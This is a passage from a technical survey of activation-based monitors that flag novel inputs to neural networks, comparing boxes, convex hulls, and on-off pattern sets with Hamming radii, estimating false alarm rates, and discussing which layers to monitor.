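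Other studies measured the feature norm, which is the square root of the sum of the feature vector's squared values. *T2FNorm* (2023) reports that familiar inputs generally have larger norms, and attributes this to the ReLU, because an active neuron marks the presence of a familiar feature. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) reports the same tendency but notes that unrecognisable images can also excite a network's filters. The difference depends on where in the network the norm is measured, so the method picks the group of layers in which the norms of familiar images most exceed those of artificial novel ones. Huang, Li and colleagues found in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) that novel inputs tend to concentrate around a single point in feature space. A box would therefore accept most of them if it contained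 that point and reject most of them if it didn't.

This pattern is not universal. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that natural images from NINCO, a collection of objects that belong to none of the ImageNet classes, had even larger norms than ImageNet images. That contradicts a basic assumption of detectors that use small norms to identify novel inputs. These images could still stay inside a box, because a norm can grow through moderate increases in many neurons, none of which passes its own maximum. The same paper found that size alone can determine whether a detector flags an image. When the vectors of novel images were scaled down to half their length or less, even to zero, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance classed every one of them as familiar.

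Building a separate box for each class can help catch novel inputs. If a neuron was active on every training input of a class, its interval for that class starts above zero, and an input that activates the neuron too weakly falls outside the box. This may be part of why boxes work on simple data. Henzinger and colleagues plot an MNIST example with two known digits and one unknown, using only two arbitrarily chosen neurons, and most images of the unknown digit lie outside every box. But even if a class has thousands of training images, a single one that leaves the neuron inactive makes the interval start at zero. An engineer can check how much protection remains by counting the intervals that start above zero.

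A high lower limit may also raise false alarms on familiar objects that are partly hidden, because they too lose some of their features. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects and left the novel ones intact, the AUROC of the highest class score fell from 67% to 54%.

Some novel inputs stay inside the box because they strongly activate familiar features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which models tend to confuse categories that closely resemble the training classes with those classes at high confidence. A bird species missing from the training data may have the same beak, wings and colouring as one that was included, so its feature vector should fall near the middle of the box. A picture of a familiar object next to a novel one is similarly hard to flag, because the familiar object supplies all the expected features.

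Richer training data can improve some detectors without improving all of them. Dietterich and Guyer added 80 classes to the training of a network that had to recognise ten, and the AUROC for detecting novel images by their highest class score rose from 76% to 89%. Novel images still activated fewer features than familiar ones, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 59%. So novel inputs may still fall inside a region drawn around the training vectors, even when another measure based on the same features separates them well.

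### Would the tightest convex region do better?

One way to remove the empty space is to replace the box with a convex hull. The convex hull of a set of vectors is the smallest region that contains all of them and every straight line between any two of its points. For class A of the toy network, the hull is a triangle with an area of 0.0054, compared with 0.0132 for the box, and it excludes the vector (0.30, 0.51), which the box accepts in its corner.

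The hull always lies inside the box, so it raises every alarm the box raises and possibly more. The box checks only 2d limits, a minimum and a maximum for each of the d neurons. The hull rejects a vector if any weighted sum of the neurons is outside its range in the training data. This amounts to checking every direction in the space, and in a high-dimensional space a new vector is almost certain to be extreme in at least one of them.

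Random points in a ball show how quickly this happens. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved a limit theorem according to which the hull of n such points fills a share of roughly

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d}{2}\, n^{-2/d}\right)$$

of the ball when d is large. For evenly spread points, this is also the chance that a new one falls inside. With n = 6,000 the formula gives about 42% for 10 dimensions, 1.5% for 20 and two in a million for 40. A box built from the same 6,000 points would accept at least 98.7% of new ones even in 40 dimensions. To keep the hull's share from vanishing, n has to grow on the order of dᵈᐟ², a necessary condition that goes back to Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi.

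The threshold depends on the shape of the distribution. *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, by Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid, showed that for points spread evenly through a cube, a number of points exponential in d is enough. That is much less than dᵈᐟ² but still out of reach for hundreds of neurons. When d exceeds n, the hull has zero volume. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a new point then almost never lies in the hull, which makes the test useless. This is the case for a layer of 2,048 neurons with 1,000 training inputs per class.

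Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun checked the effect on real images in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021). They randomly picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 features of a network pretrained on ImageNet, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images on those features.

| Features | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
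| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

The training sets had 50,000 images for MNIST and CIFAR and a million for ImageNet. For comparison, a box over 30 features and 50,000 exchangeable inputs should flag at most 0.12% of new familiar inputs, whereas the hull flags 86% on MNIST and practically all on CIFAR. (The paper also quotes a threshold of 2ᵈᐟ²/d points for a ball and attributes it to Bárány and Füredi. That number is far too low for this purpose. It belongs to a different problem, roughly how many points one can draw before any of them falls inside the hull of the rest.)

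Test images come from the same source as the training images, and networks classify them well, so falling outside the hull does not make them novel. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an input lies inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a network will perform. A monitor that used the hull would flag nearly every input, familiar or novel, so an alarm would carry almost no information. Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons, which are tighter than boxes but looser than the hull, and found that they did not beat boxes over several layers.

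Researchers also disagree about whether neurons are the right coordinates for drawing a hull. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to find a small set of coordinates underlying the values of the last hidden layer. In those coordinates, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images, and better models needed fewer coordinates. *Over-parameterization* (2022), however, argues that image classification requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space.

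The two findings are compatible. Balestriero and colleagues use artificial data to show that a curve, which needs only one coordinate to describe it, can wind through so many dimensions that new points on it nearly always fall outside the hull. Whether they fall outside depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. An autoencoder can straighten the curve, but picking out individual neurons cannot. However, Bonnasse-Gahot found that even in the straightened coordinates, hull membership did not seem to be the relevant criterion for whether a network generalises well.

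## Why do sets of on-off patterns have the same two failures?

A pattern set is a list of on-off strings, and a familiar input sets off a false alarm when its string is not on the list. This can happen even if each neuron's value is ordinary. For example, if the stored strings are 110, 101 and 011, then 111 causes an alarm, although each bit is 1 in two of the three stored strings. A pattern set therefore checks combinations of neurons, while a box checks only each neuron's minimum and maximum. But 40 neurons have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations, and an MNIST class has only about 6,000 training images to record them from.

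### The chance of an unseen pattern

With a Hamming radius of zero, the false alarm rate is the total probability of all the strings that familiar inputs can produce but no stored input did. Statisticians call this the missing mass. If string s occurs with probability p_s and the n stored inputs are independent, its expected value is

$$\sum_s p_s (1-p_s)^n$$

as Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, write it. Each term is the chance that a new input produces s, times the chance that none of the n stored inputs did. A rare string adds very little to the sum, but there can be a great many rare strings.

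During the Second World War, Alan Turing's codebreaking team found a simple estimate of the missing mass, now called the Good-Turing estimate. It is the share of the sample whose pattern occurs exactly once. The reasoning resembles the counting argument for boxes, since a monitor built without one training input will flag that input only if no other input has the same pattern. On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/n.

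The Good-Turing estimator is accurate for large rates. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, so its typical error with 6,000 inputs is at most about one percentage point. Small rates are harder to estimate, because an error of one point hardly matters for a rate of 30% but is ten times as large as a rate of 0.1%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme* (2014) notes that no estimator has a small relative error for every distribution.

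*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) extends the idea to monitors that accept anything within a distance r of a stored point. The false alarm rate is then the chance that a new familiar input is further than r from every stored point, and the estimate becomes the share of training inputs that are further than r from every other training input. Maurer proves that the estimate's root-mean-square error is at most √(7/n) for n training inputs, or 3.4 percentage points for 6,000. An engineer can therefore estimate the false alarm rate at any Hamming radius from the stored strings alone.

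As with boxes, this estimate assumes that the stored inputs are exchangeable with new ones. If the network's patterns are more regular on its training data than on new inputs, the estimate will be too low, and the alarm rate on held-out inputs will show by how much.

In large networks the estimate can come close to 100%. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, recorded the on-off pattern of all the ReLU neurons in a network and computed a redundancy ratio, (n − m)/n, where m is the number of different patterns among n inputs. The ratio was almost zero for the convolutional networks they trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A ratio of 1% means that at least 98% of the inputs have a pattern that no other input shares, so a monitor with r = 0 would flag about 98% or more of new inputs. In networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, the ratio fell from nearly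 1 to almost zero as the layer widened.

### A model with 40 neurons

Rare strings accumulate quickly in a toy model where a class has one usual pattern over 40 neurons. On a familiar input, each neuron departs from that pattern independently with probability 0.05, so two neurons depart on average. After storing the strings of 6,000 familiar inputs, the monitor holds about 2,600 different strings, about 2,000 of which occurred only once.

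A given string with two departures turns up about 2.1 times on average in 6,000 inputs, so the monitor is missing only 12% of these strings. A given string with three departures turns up 0.11 times on average, so the monitor is missing 89% of them. Nearly a third of familiar inputs have three or more departures, and these inputs cause most of the false alarms.

To get a detection rate as well, suppose that novel inputs depart from the usual pattern three times as often, with probability 0.15 per neuron.

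| Hamming radius (r) | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 95% |
| 1 | 10% | 81% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 38% |

Changing the radius trades false alarms against missed novel inputs along a fixed curve, much as changing the number of neurons did for boxes. At r = 2, the monitor still flags one in 43 familiar inputs and already misses two in five novel ones.

More data reduces false alarms less for a set of on-off patterns than for a box. Storing ten times as many inputs cuts a box's false alarm rate about tenfold when that rate is low. For the pattern set at r = 0, the rate falls only from 34% to 19%, because 60,000 inputs still don't include most strings with four or more departures.

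### Distances with 400 neurons

With 400 neurons of the same kind, a familiar input has about 20 departures. A stored one also has about 20, mostly on different neurons, so two familiar strings differ in 38 bits on average. The nearest of the 6,000 stored strings is typically about 24 bits away. A monitor with a radius of 0 to 3, the whole useful range for 40 neurons, would therefore flag practically every familiar input. It would need a radius of 29 to accept nine in ten.

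This is an instance of distance concentration. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues showed in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* that, under broad conditions, the distance to the nearest data point approaches the distance to the farthest as the number of dimensions grows. They found that this can occur with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions in real and synthetic data. In the toy model with 40 neurons, a typical familiar input is about 0 bits from the nearest stored string and 10 bits from the farthest. These distances are about 24 and 56 bits with 400 neurons, and about 330 and 430 with 4,000.

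It would be too quick to conclude that distance is useless in high dimensions. If all familiar strings lie at similar distances from one another, a monitor can still work, provided that novel strings lie further away. Whether they do depends on what the extra neurons respond to. Score each input by its number of departures from the usual pattern, and compare three monitors by AUROC:

- With the original 40 neurons, it is 94%.
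- With 400 neurons that all depart three times as often on novel inputs, it is almost 100%. A radius of about 38 around the stored strings would keep both error rates well below 1%.
- With the original 40 and another 360 that behave the same on familiar and novel inputs, it drops to 73%. The irrelevant neurons add about 18 departures to every input, and the random variation in that number hides most of the four extra departures that mark a novel one.

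So the harm comes from irrelevant neurons, since relevant ones help even as distances concentrate. Assuming independence makes the second monitor look better than it would be in practice, because 400 real neurons would share much of the same information.

There is some evidence that distances between real patterns remain informative. He et al. classified each MNIST image by the labels of the training images with the most similar patterns. Accuracy was 98.6% to 99.5% for five convolutional networks, although hardly any two training images shared a pattern. However, this only tests whether patterns can separate known classes, which may be easier than recognising an unknown class.

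High dimensions also make a monitor sensitive to which inputs happen to be in the sample. Maurer gives the example of data spread over the surface of a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, plus a rare point at the centre. Suppose the monitor accepts any input within 1.2 of a stored point. Nearly every new surface point is farther than that from all the stored surface points, but every surface point is within 1.2 of the centre. Adding the centre point to the sample therefore cuts the false alarm rate from close to 100% to close to 0%.

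The usual pattern is the centre of the toy model. With 400 neurons, the chance that a given input reproduces it exactly is about one in a billion, so the monitor will almost certainly never record it. An engineer can still work it out by taking each neuron's more common state. With a radius of 27, that one pattern accepts 95% of familiar inputs, about as many as all 6,000 recorded patterns accept with a radius of 30.

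### When the accepted strings fill the space

Raising the radius can also make a monitor accept almost anything. The set of strings within r bits of a stored one is its Hamming ball, and over d neurons it contains

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r} \binom{d}{i}$$

strings. For 21 neurons and r = 3, that is 1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 = 1,562 out of 2,097,152 possible strings. One of the first published monitors, which Cheng and colleagues built in 2018 for the stop signs in GTSRB, had this many neurons and used radii up to 3. They don't state how many strings it stored. The table takes 780 training images as a working figure and assumes that every image gave a different string and that no balls overlap.

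| Hamming radius (r) | Strings in one ball | Largest share of all strings that 780 balls can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 22 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 232 | 8.6% |
| 3 | 1,562 | 58% |
| 4 | 7,547 | 100% |

At r = 3, the monitor might accept more than half of all possible strings, though the true share is probably lower. The monitor flagged a third of new stop signs at r = 0, which by the Good-Turing argument suggests that about a third of the stored inputs had a string of their own. If so, the 780 inputs would yield at most about 520 different strings. These would cover at most 39% of the space at r = 3, and overlaps would reduce that share.

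With 40 neurons and r = 2, 6,000 balls contain at most 4.9 million of the 1.1 trillion possible strings, or about four in a million, so a random string would almost never pass. But real inputs don't produce random strings, and an input that the network gets wrong can produce a string very close to a stored pattern.

### The 2018 experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested monitors on two image classifiers. The MNIST network was 98.81% accurate on validation images, and its monitor covered all 40 neurons of the last hidden layer. The GTSRB network was 96.73% accurate, and its monitor covered only the stop sign class and a quarter of the 84 neurons in the last hidden layer, chosen for their influence on the output.

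| Network | Hamming radius (r) | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

With a larger radius, the monitors flagged fewer images, and a larger share of the flagged images were misclassified. On MNIST, the network misclassified 1.19% of all images, and even at r = 0 a flagged image was nine times as likely as the average image to be misclassified.

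The table doesn't report how many errors the monitor missed, but one can work this out for MNIST. The percentages match a validation set of 10,000 images, 119 of them misclassified. The monitor flagged 82 of these errors at r = 0 (a 69% detection rate), 44 at r = 1 (37%) and 19 at r = 2 (16%). Its false alarm rate, the share of correctly classified images it flagged, fell from 6.9% to 1.6% and then to 0.4%. At r = 2 it rarely raised false alarms but missed five errors in six, even though it accepted only a few strings in a million.

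The stop sign results look better. They are consistent with 240 images, of which the monitor flagged 79, 36, 17 and 11 as the radius r grew from 0 to 3. Of those flagged images, 8, 7, 7 and 6 were errors. The larger radius therefore removed 66 of 71 false alarms and lost only two detections, though a difference of two images could easily be luck. The paper gives no error count for this class alone, so the number of errors the monitor missed is unknown.

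Every image in both tests was a digit or traffic sign from a class the network had learned, and the results measure how well the monitors found misclassifications. They do not show whether the stop sign monitor would flag a kind of sign the network had not been trained on, or whether the large share of strings it may accept at r = 3 would matter in practice.

The MNIST figures also test the toy model. With the departure probability lowered from 5% to 1.7%, the model reproduces the 7.7% of images flagged at r = 0. It then predicts 0.6% at r = 1 and 0.05% at r = 2, but the monitor flagged 2.01% and 0.6%. Increasing the radius removed false alarms more slowly than it would if neurons departed independently, as the model assumes. Real departures seem to cluster, with most digits close to a common pattern and a few departing on many neurons at once.

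### How many patterns does a network use?

The number of possible patterns matters less if a network only produces a few of them. Berend and Kontorovich prove that if N patterns are possible and n inputs are stored, the expected missing mass is at most e^(−n/N) when n is no larger than N, and at most N/(en) when n is larger, where e is about 2.718. Ten neurons have 1,024 patterns, so with 6,000 stored inputs the expected false alarm rate at r = 0 is at most 6.3%, however the patterns are distributed. If 40 neurons produced all of their possible patterns, the bound would be almost 100%.

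Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, found that networks produce far fewer patterns than the possible number, which can grow exponentially with depth. They proved that under reasonable conditions the average number of patterns in a given volume of input space grows no faster than the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, regardless of depth. They also trained networks on MNIST and counted the patterns on planes through the origin and two training images. A network with N neurons had roughly N²/2 patterns on such a plane, and the count changed little during training. For 96 neurons, that is about 4,600 patterns, compared with 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) conceivable ones.

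This doesn't by itself rescue a pattern monitor. A plane has two dimensions and an MNIST image has 784. When the input has more dimensions than there are neurons, the theorem permits all 2ᵈ patterns. The number is small only if familiar inputs vary in few directions. For d neurons that read the input directly, a classical formula gives the number of patterns on a flat slice with k dimensions, provided that the weights are in general position:

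$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{d}{i}$$

This number is also the size of a Hamming ball of radius k. For 40 neurons, it is 821 patterns with two directions of variation, 10,701 with three and 760,099 with five. With 6,000 stored inputs, the bound on the false alarm rate is 5%, 57% and 99% respectively. So the guarantee disappears when familiar inputs vary in a few more directions, even if the number of neurons stays the same.

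The same count affects how to interpret the coverage of Hamming balls. If a network can produce only a small fraction of the 2ᵈ strings, a monitor that accepts a tiny share of all strings may still accept most of the ones the network can produce.

Patterns also repeat more in some layers than in others. He et al. trained networks with five hidden layers of 40 neurons each on CIFAR-10. The redundancy ratio was almost always zero in the first layer and rose gradually towards the last. A monitor on a late layer is therefore more likely to have already recorded a new input's pattern.

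Novel inputs can share patterns too. When He and colleagues fed random noise to networks trained on MNIST, the redundancy ratio was above 0.8, so 1,000 noise images produced fewer than 200 distinct patterns. The monitor may therefore accept or reject a large batch of such images depending on whether a few patterns are on its list.

### More than one threshold per neuron

An on-off pattern records whether each neuron is active, but not how strongly. If a neuron is on for every training input, or off for every one, its bit can still reveal a novel input that flips it, but not one that changes only how strongly the neuron is active.

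One remedy is to move the threshold away from zero. Cheng mentions using the average of a neuron's recorded values. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a later detector that sets each threshold at a percentile, so that each bit separates high values from low ones.

Cheng's two-bit version uses three thresholds, c₁ < c₂ < c₃, and labels the four intervals 00, 01, 10 and 11. Both older monitors are special cases. Setting c₁ to minus infinity, c₂ to the recorded minimum and c₃ to the recorded maximum gives a box. Moving c₁ to minus infinity and c₃ to plus infinity leaves only c₂, which gives the on-off pattern.

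Adding thresholds to the existing one makes the region finer, so at r = 0 false alarms can only rise and misses can only fall. In the toy model with 40 neurons, if a neuron leaves its usual interval on 20% of familiar inputs instead of 5%, and moves to each of the other three intervals equally often, the false alarm rate rises from 34% to over 99.9%.

A Hamming radius is also harder to interpret with two bits per neuron because, as Cheng and colleagues note in the tutorial, the distance loses its physical meaning. Moving from interval 01 to its neighbour 10 changes two bits, but jumping from 00 to 10, which skips an interval, changes only one. Using one bit per threshold solves this. The four intervals are then written as 000, 001, 011 and 111, and the distance is the number of thresholds crossed. However, this encoding needs three bits per neuron instead of two, and binary decision diagrams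 become impractical beyond a few hundred bits.

Cheng's monitor accepts only the changes that a small disturbance could cause, rather than every string within r bits. The method calculates how far each neuron's value could move if the input, or the values in an earlier layer, shifted slightly. If a value might cross a threshold, the monitor accepts the intervals on both sides of it. In a laboratory test with a network that steered a vehicle around a track, this reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor still detected dark conditions, a construction site and ice on the track about as often. Some other monitors that Cheng tried had no false alarms, but they hardly ever raised a warning.

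## Which layer should be monitored?

A monitor can only detect a difference that exists in the layer it reads. Each layer computes its values from the layer before it, so two inputs with identical values in one layer also have identical values in every later layer. A layer can discard the difference between a novel input and a familiar one, and a monitor on any later layer then cannot detect it.

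A later layer can still be better to monitor, because a box checks each neuron's value separately and can miss an unusual combination of values. Suppose two neurons have values a and b that range from 0 to 1 on familiar inputs but never differ by more than 0.1. A novel input with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 is inside the box, even though its values differ by 0.8. If a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a − b), its value is at most 0.1 on familiar inputs and 0.8 on the novel one, so a box on that layer raises an alarm.

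The next layer can also hide a difference. If familiar values of a and b stay between 0.4 and 0.6, the first box flags the same novel input. But a later neuron that computes ReLU(a + b) outputs 1.0, which is in the middle of its familiar range.

In later layers, training favours neurons that help distinguish the training classes. Yahiaoui and colleagues describe early layers as mostly preserving distances between raw inputs, and late layers as placing inputs close together if the network treats them alike. Raw distance is a poor measure of similarity between images, since two photographs of the same object can differ in nearly every pixel. The main argument for monitoring late layers is therefore that they group inputs by how the network treats them, and Henzinger and colleagues built their monitor on that assumption.

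The other argument for monitoring a late layer is that it usually has fewer values. A convolutional layer applies a set of small filters at every position in the image, and the outputs of one filter form a channel. With 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, the layer has 65,536 values. By the rule of 2d/α, a two-sided box over all of them needs about 2.6 million inputs per class to guarantee an expected false alarm rate of 5%, compared with 20,480 for a late layer of 512 neurons. Yahiaoui and colleagues avoid this by reducing each channel to its lowest value, its highest value and the share of positions where it is active, which leaves 192 numbers. These numbers also change less when an object moves a few pixels to the side.

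### Does the intrinsic dimension settle it?

A layer's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of parameters that can describe its values. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, found that in trained networks it is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of neurons, and that it first rises across the layers and then falls towards the output. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the same rise and fall in networks trained on the image datasets Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

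The usual estimates of intrinsic dimension don't show that late layers escape the curse of dimensionality, because they must be measuring something other than the true intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the true intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next if the layers are Lipschitz, meaning that they stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. ReLU and ordinary linear and convolutional layers are all Lipschitz, yet the 2019 study of compression and expansion measured an average increase by a factor of 1.16 at each ReLU step.

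The estimates come from distances between neighbours. If T₁ and T₂ are the distances from one feature vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, a common estimate at that point is

$$\frac{1}{\ln(T_2/T_1)}$$

This gives about 10 if the second neighbour is 10% further away than the first, and about 20 if it is 5% further away. The estimate rises as the neighbours' distances become more equal. Schulte and Rügamer saw this in the early layers of three language models. They also found, in both convolutional networks and transformers, that the estimates closely follow a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over directions.

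For a box monitor, this spread is arguably more useful to know than the true dimension. If the variance in late layers is concentrated in a few directions, many neurons there probably rise and fall together. This correlation keeps the false alarm rate further below its limit, but it also leaves more of the box empty.

Even a correct estimate of the intrinsic dimension would not give the false alarm rate. Suppose familiar inputs vary along a single line, and each of 40 neurons responds only near its own point on that line, more strongly the closer the input is. A new input exceeds a neuron's recorded maximum if it is closer to that neuron's point than all n training inputs were, which has probability 1/(n + 1). If the points are far apart, a new input almost never exceeds the maximums of two neurons at once. The false alarm rate is then about 40/(n + 1), the highest possible for 40 neurons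 with a floor at zero, even though the intrinsic dimension is one.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is the tendency of a classifier's late-layer features to move towards the average of their class during training. When the collapse is complete, the class averages also lie as far apart as possible, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest average. Researchers have recently disagreed on whether this helps a monitor, although such tight, well-separated classes seem ideal for one.

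Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measured collapse in different layers of a VGG17, a convolutional network, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Across layers and four sets of novel images, stronger collapse correlated with better novelty detection (0.77) and worse transfer (−0.60). They tested transfer by training a new classifier on each layer's features to recognise unfamiliar classes. So a layer can lose detail about unfamiliar classes and still be more useful for detecting that an input is unfamiliar. This answers part of the case against late layers, though the evidence is correlational and comes from one network, and the novelty score combines the network's class scores instead of checking whether activations fall inside a box.

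Two later papers emphasise the harm. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that networks trained on a single domain lose especially many of the directions in which their features could vary. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that the compression makes detectors miss simple geometric structures. Researchers also disagree about what Haas and colleagues showed. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites them as finding that features close to collapse make familiar and novel inputs harder to separate, while Harun and colleagues cite them as showing that inducing collapse improves the separation.

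Both effects are possible because collapse describes only the training classes, not where novel inputs land. If novel inputs land between the class averages, the monitor misses fewer of them when the boxes are smaller. If the network no longer responds to the features that make them unusual, they may land so close to an average that even a tiny box contains them and the monitor accepts them.

Collapse does not reduce the false alarm rate of a tight box if new inputs are exchangeable with the training inputs. Collapse could also make this assumption fail badly. Suppose a neuron's values are normally distributed and spread twice as widely on new familiar inputs as on the 1,000 training inputs. The chance that a new value is out of range then rises from 0.2% to about 11%, and a box over 40 independent neurons flags 99% of familiar inputs. An engineer who monitors a strongly collapsed layer therefore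 has a particular reason to measure the false alarm rate on held-out data.

Harun and colleagues propose a training method that discourages collapse in the main part of the network, which keeps its features useful for new tasks, and encourages it in an extra block before the classifier. A monitor would presumably go on that block, but this requires control over training, and many monitors have to work with a network that is already trained.

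### Comparing single layers

Wu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of individual layers monitored with boxes. They built 480 monitors for networks trained on MNIST, one for each combination of ten digits, the last four layers and twelve clustering settings. The test set contained 10,000 digits and, as novel inputs, 10,000 pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST. For each layer, they plotted precision (the share of alarms that were correct) against recall (the share of inputs that should have raised an alarm and did) as the clustering changed.

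The output layer, which has only ten values to monitor, did best on MNIST. But in the same experiment with Fashion-MNIST as the training data, the fourth-to-last layer beat the last three in most cases. The researchers concluded that there was not yet a general law for predicting the best layer.

The difference may arise because networks separate clothes less cleanly than digits. Henzinger and colleagues' networks reached 91% to 99% test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, depending on the number of classes learned, and 99% on MNIST. Less certain class scores vary more, which widens the boxes on the output layer. Nobody has tested this explanation in these experiments, and the two data sets also differ in other ways.

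### Adding earlier layers

Henzinger and colleagues tested every combination of the last three hidden layers on MNIST. They trained networks on the first k digits, varying k from two to nine, and treated the remaining digits as novel.

The last layer alone was precise enough when the network had been trained on many digits, but when it had been trained on few, the combination of layers detected more than any single layer. This fits the idea that late layers discard information irrelevant to the task. A network trained only to tell 0 from 1 can discard most of what distinguishes a 5 from an 8, whereas a network trained on nine digits has to keep more of it.

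The plots exaggerate how much the benefit shrinks as k grows, because they show detections as a share of all test images. The test set always contained all ten digits, so about 80% of the images were novel when the network knew two digits and about 10% when it knew nine, which left much less room for a visible improvement at nine. The comparison between layers is still fair for any given k.

Yahiaoui and colleagues varied which layers they monitored in a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on larger benchmarks. They started with the penultimate layer, whose features the network uses to compute the class scores, and added one to four of the last convolutional layers. The far-novelty images were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The near-novelty images came from Tiny ImageNet and from whichever of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the network was not trained on. The table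 gives AUROC.

| Monitored layers | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 92.52% | 90.04% | 83.48% | 79.62% |
| With 1 convolutional layer | 92.94% | 90.25% | 84.74% | 77.73% |
| With 2 | 94.47% | 90.67% | 88.03% | 77.45% |
| With 3 | 95.24% | 90.75% | 90.01% | 77.05% |
| With 4 | 95.45% | 90.68% | 89.91% | 76.21% |

Monitoring earlier layers improves detection of far novelty by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 on CIFAR-100, although the fourth layer adds almost nothing. For near novelty, the CIFAR-10 result barely changes, and the CIFAR-100 result falls by 3.4 points.

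Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute the split to what the layers respond to. A neuron in an early convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the image, so its values reflect edges, colours and fine textures. A page of handwriting differs from a photograph in all of these, but the patches in a photograph of an unfamiliar animal look like those in any other photograph, so the added values mostly contribute noise.

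The way they combine the values probably matters too. Their score counts how many values lie outside their intervals, weighting every value equally. In a standard ResNet-18, the last convolutional layers have 512 channels each, so with three summaries per channel, the first added layer contributes 1,536 values, compared with 512 from the penultimate layer. Adding that layer reduces the penultimate layer's share of the values from 100% to 25% and accounts for 1.9 of the 3.4 points lost on CIFAR-100. A score that gave each layer equal weight might avoid some of the loss. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, which makes its intervals less reliable.

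These results don't contradict the success of the output layer on MNIST, even though clothes are far novelty for a digit classifier. Wu and colleagues compared layers one at a time, whereas Yahiaoui and colleagues always kept the penultimate layer. Their final setup added two convolutional layers for the CIFAR networks and one for the ImageNet networks. The penultimate layer plus one or two convolutional layers seems a sensible starting point for a convolutional network, with more layers if far novelty is the main worry.

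### Transformers and object detectors

In a transformer, size gives little reason to prefer one layer over another, because layers often have the same width throughout. In the three language models that Schulte and Rügamer examined, every layer represents a token (a word or part of one) with 4,096 values. These values can be negative, so a box over all of them needs about 164,000 inputs at any layer to guarantee an expected false alarm rate of 5%.

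The magnitude of the representations also grows from layer to layer in these models, and a normalisation step after the last layer changes them drastically. A tight box adapts to any scale, but a fixed margin that suits one layer may be far too narrow or too wide for another. The engineer must also decide whether the monitor reads the values before or after the normalisation.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) suggests that images of the same class group together abruptly, close to the output, in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, but more gradually in a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches). Moving a monitor a few layers back from the output may therefore reduce its performance less in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network.

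Yahiaoui and colleagues tested boxes on two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, using the output of the last block of layers. With a score that averages over the possible classes, the boxes reached near-novelty AUROCs of 82.3% and 83.0%, the highest in their comparison. Far-novelty AUROCs were 92.0% and 93.0%, slightly below the best. The last block is evidently usable, but they didn't try earlier blocks, so the experiment can't show whether it is the best choice.

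An object detector must locate objects as well as classify them, so its late layers can't discard position as freely as a classifier's can. A box monitor's intervals therefore have to cover variation in position too. The case for monitoring late layers is probably weaker for detectors, and results from classifiers are at most a rough guide.

### How to combine layers

An engineer who monitors several layers can join their values into one long feature vector, or run one monitor per layer and accept an input only if every monitor accepts it. With a single box per class, both designs accept the same inputs.

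In the second design, the combined monitor rejects whatever any layer rejects. If layer i has a false alarm rate of Fᵢ, the combined rate F satisfies

$$\max_i F_i \le F \le \sum_i F_i$$

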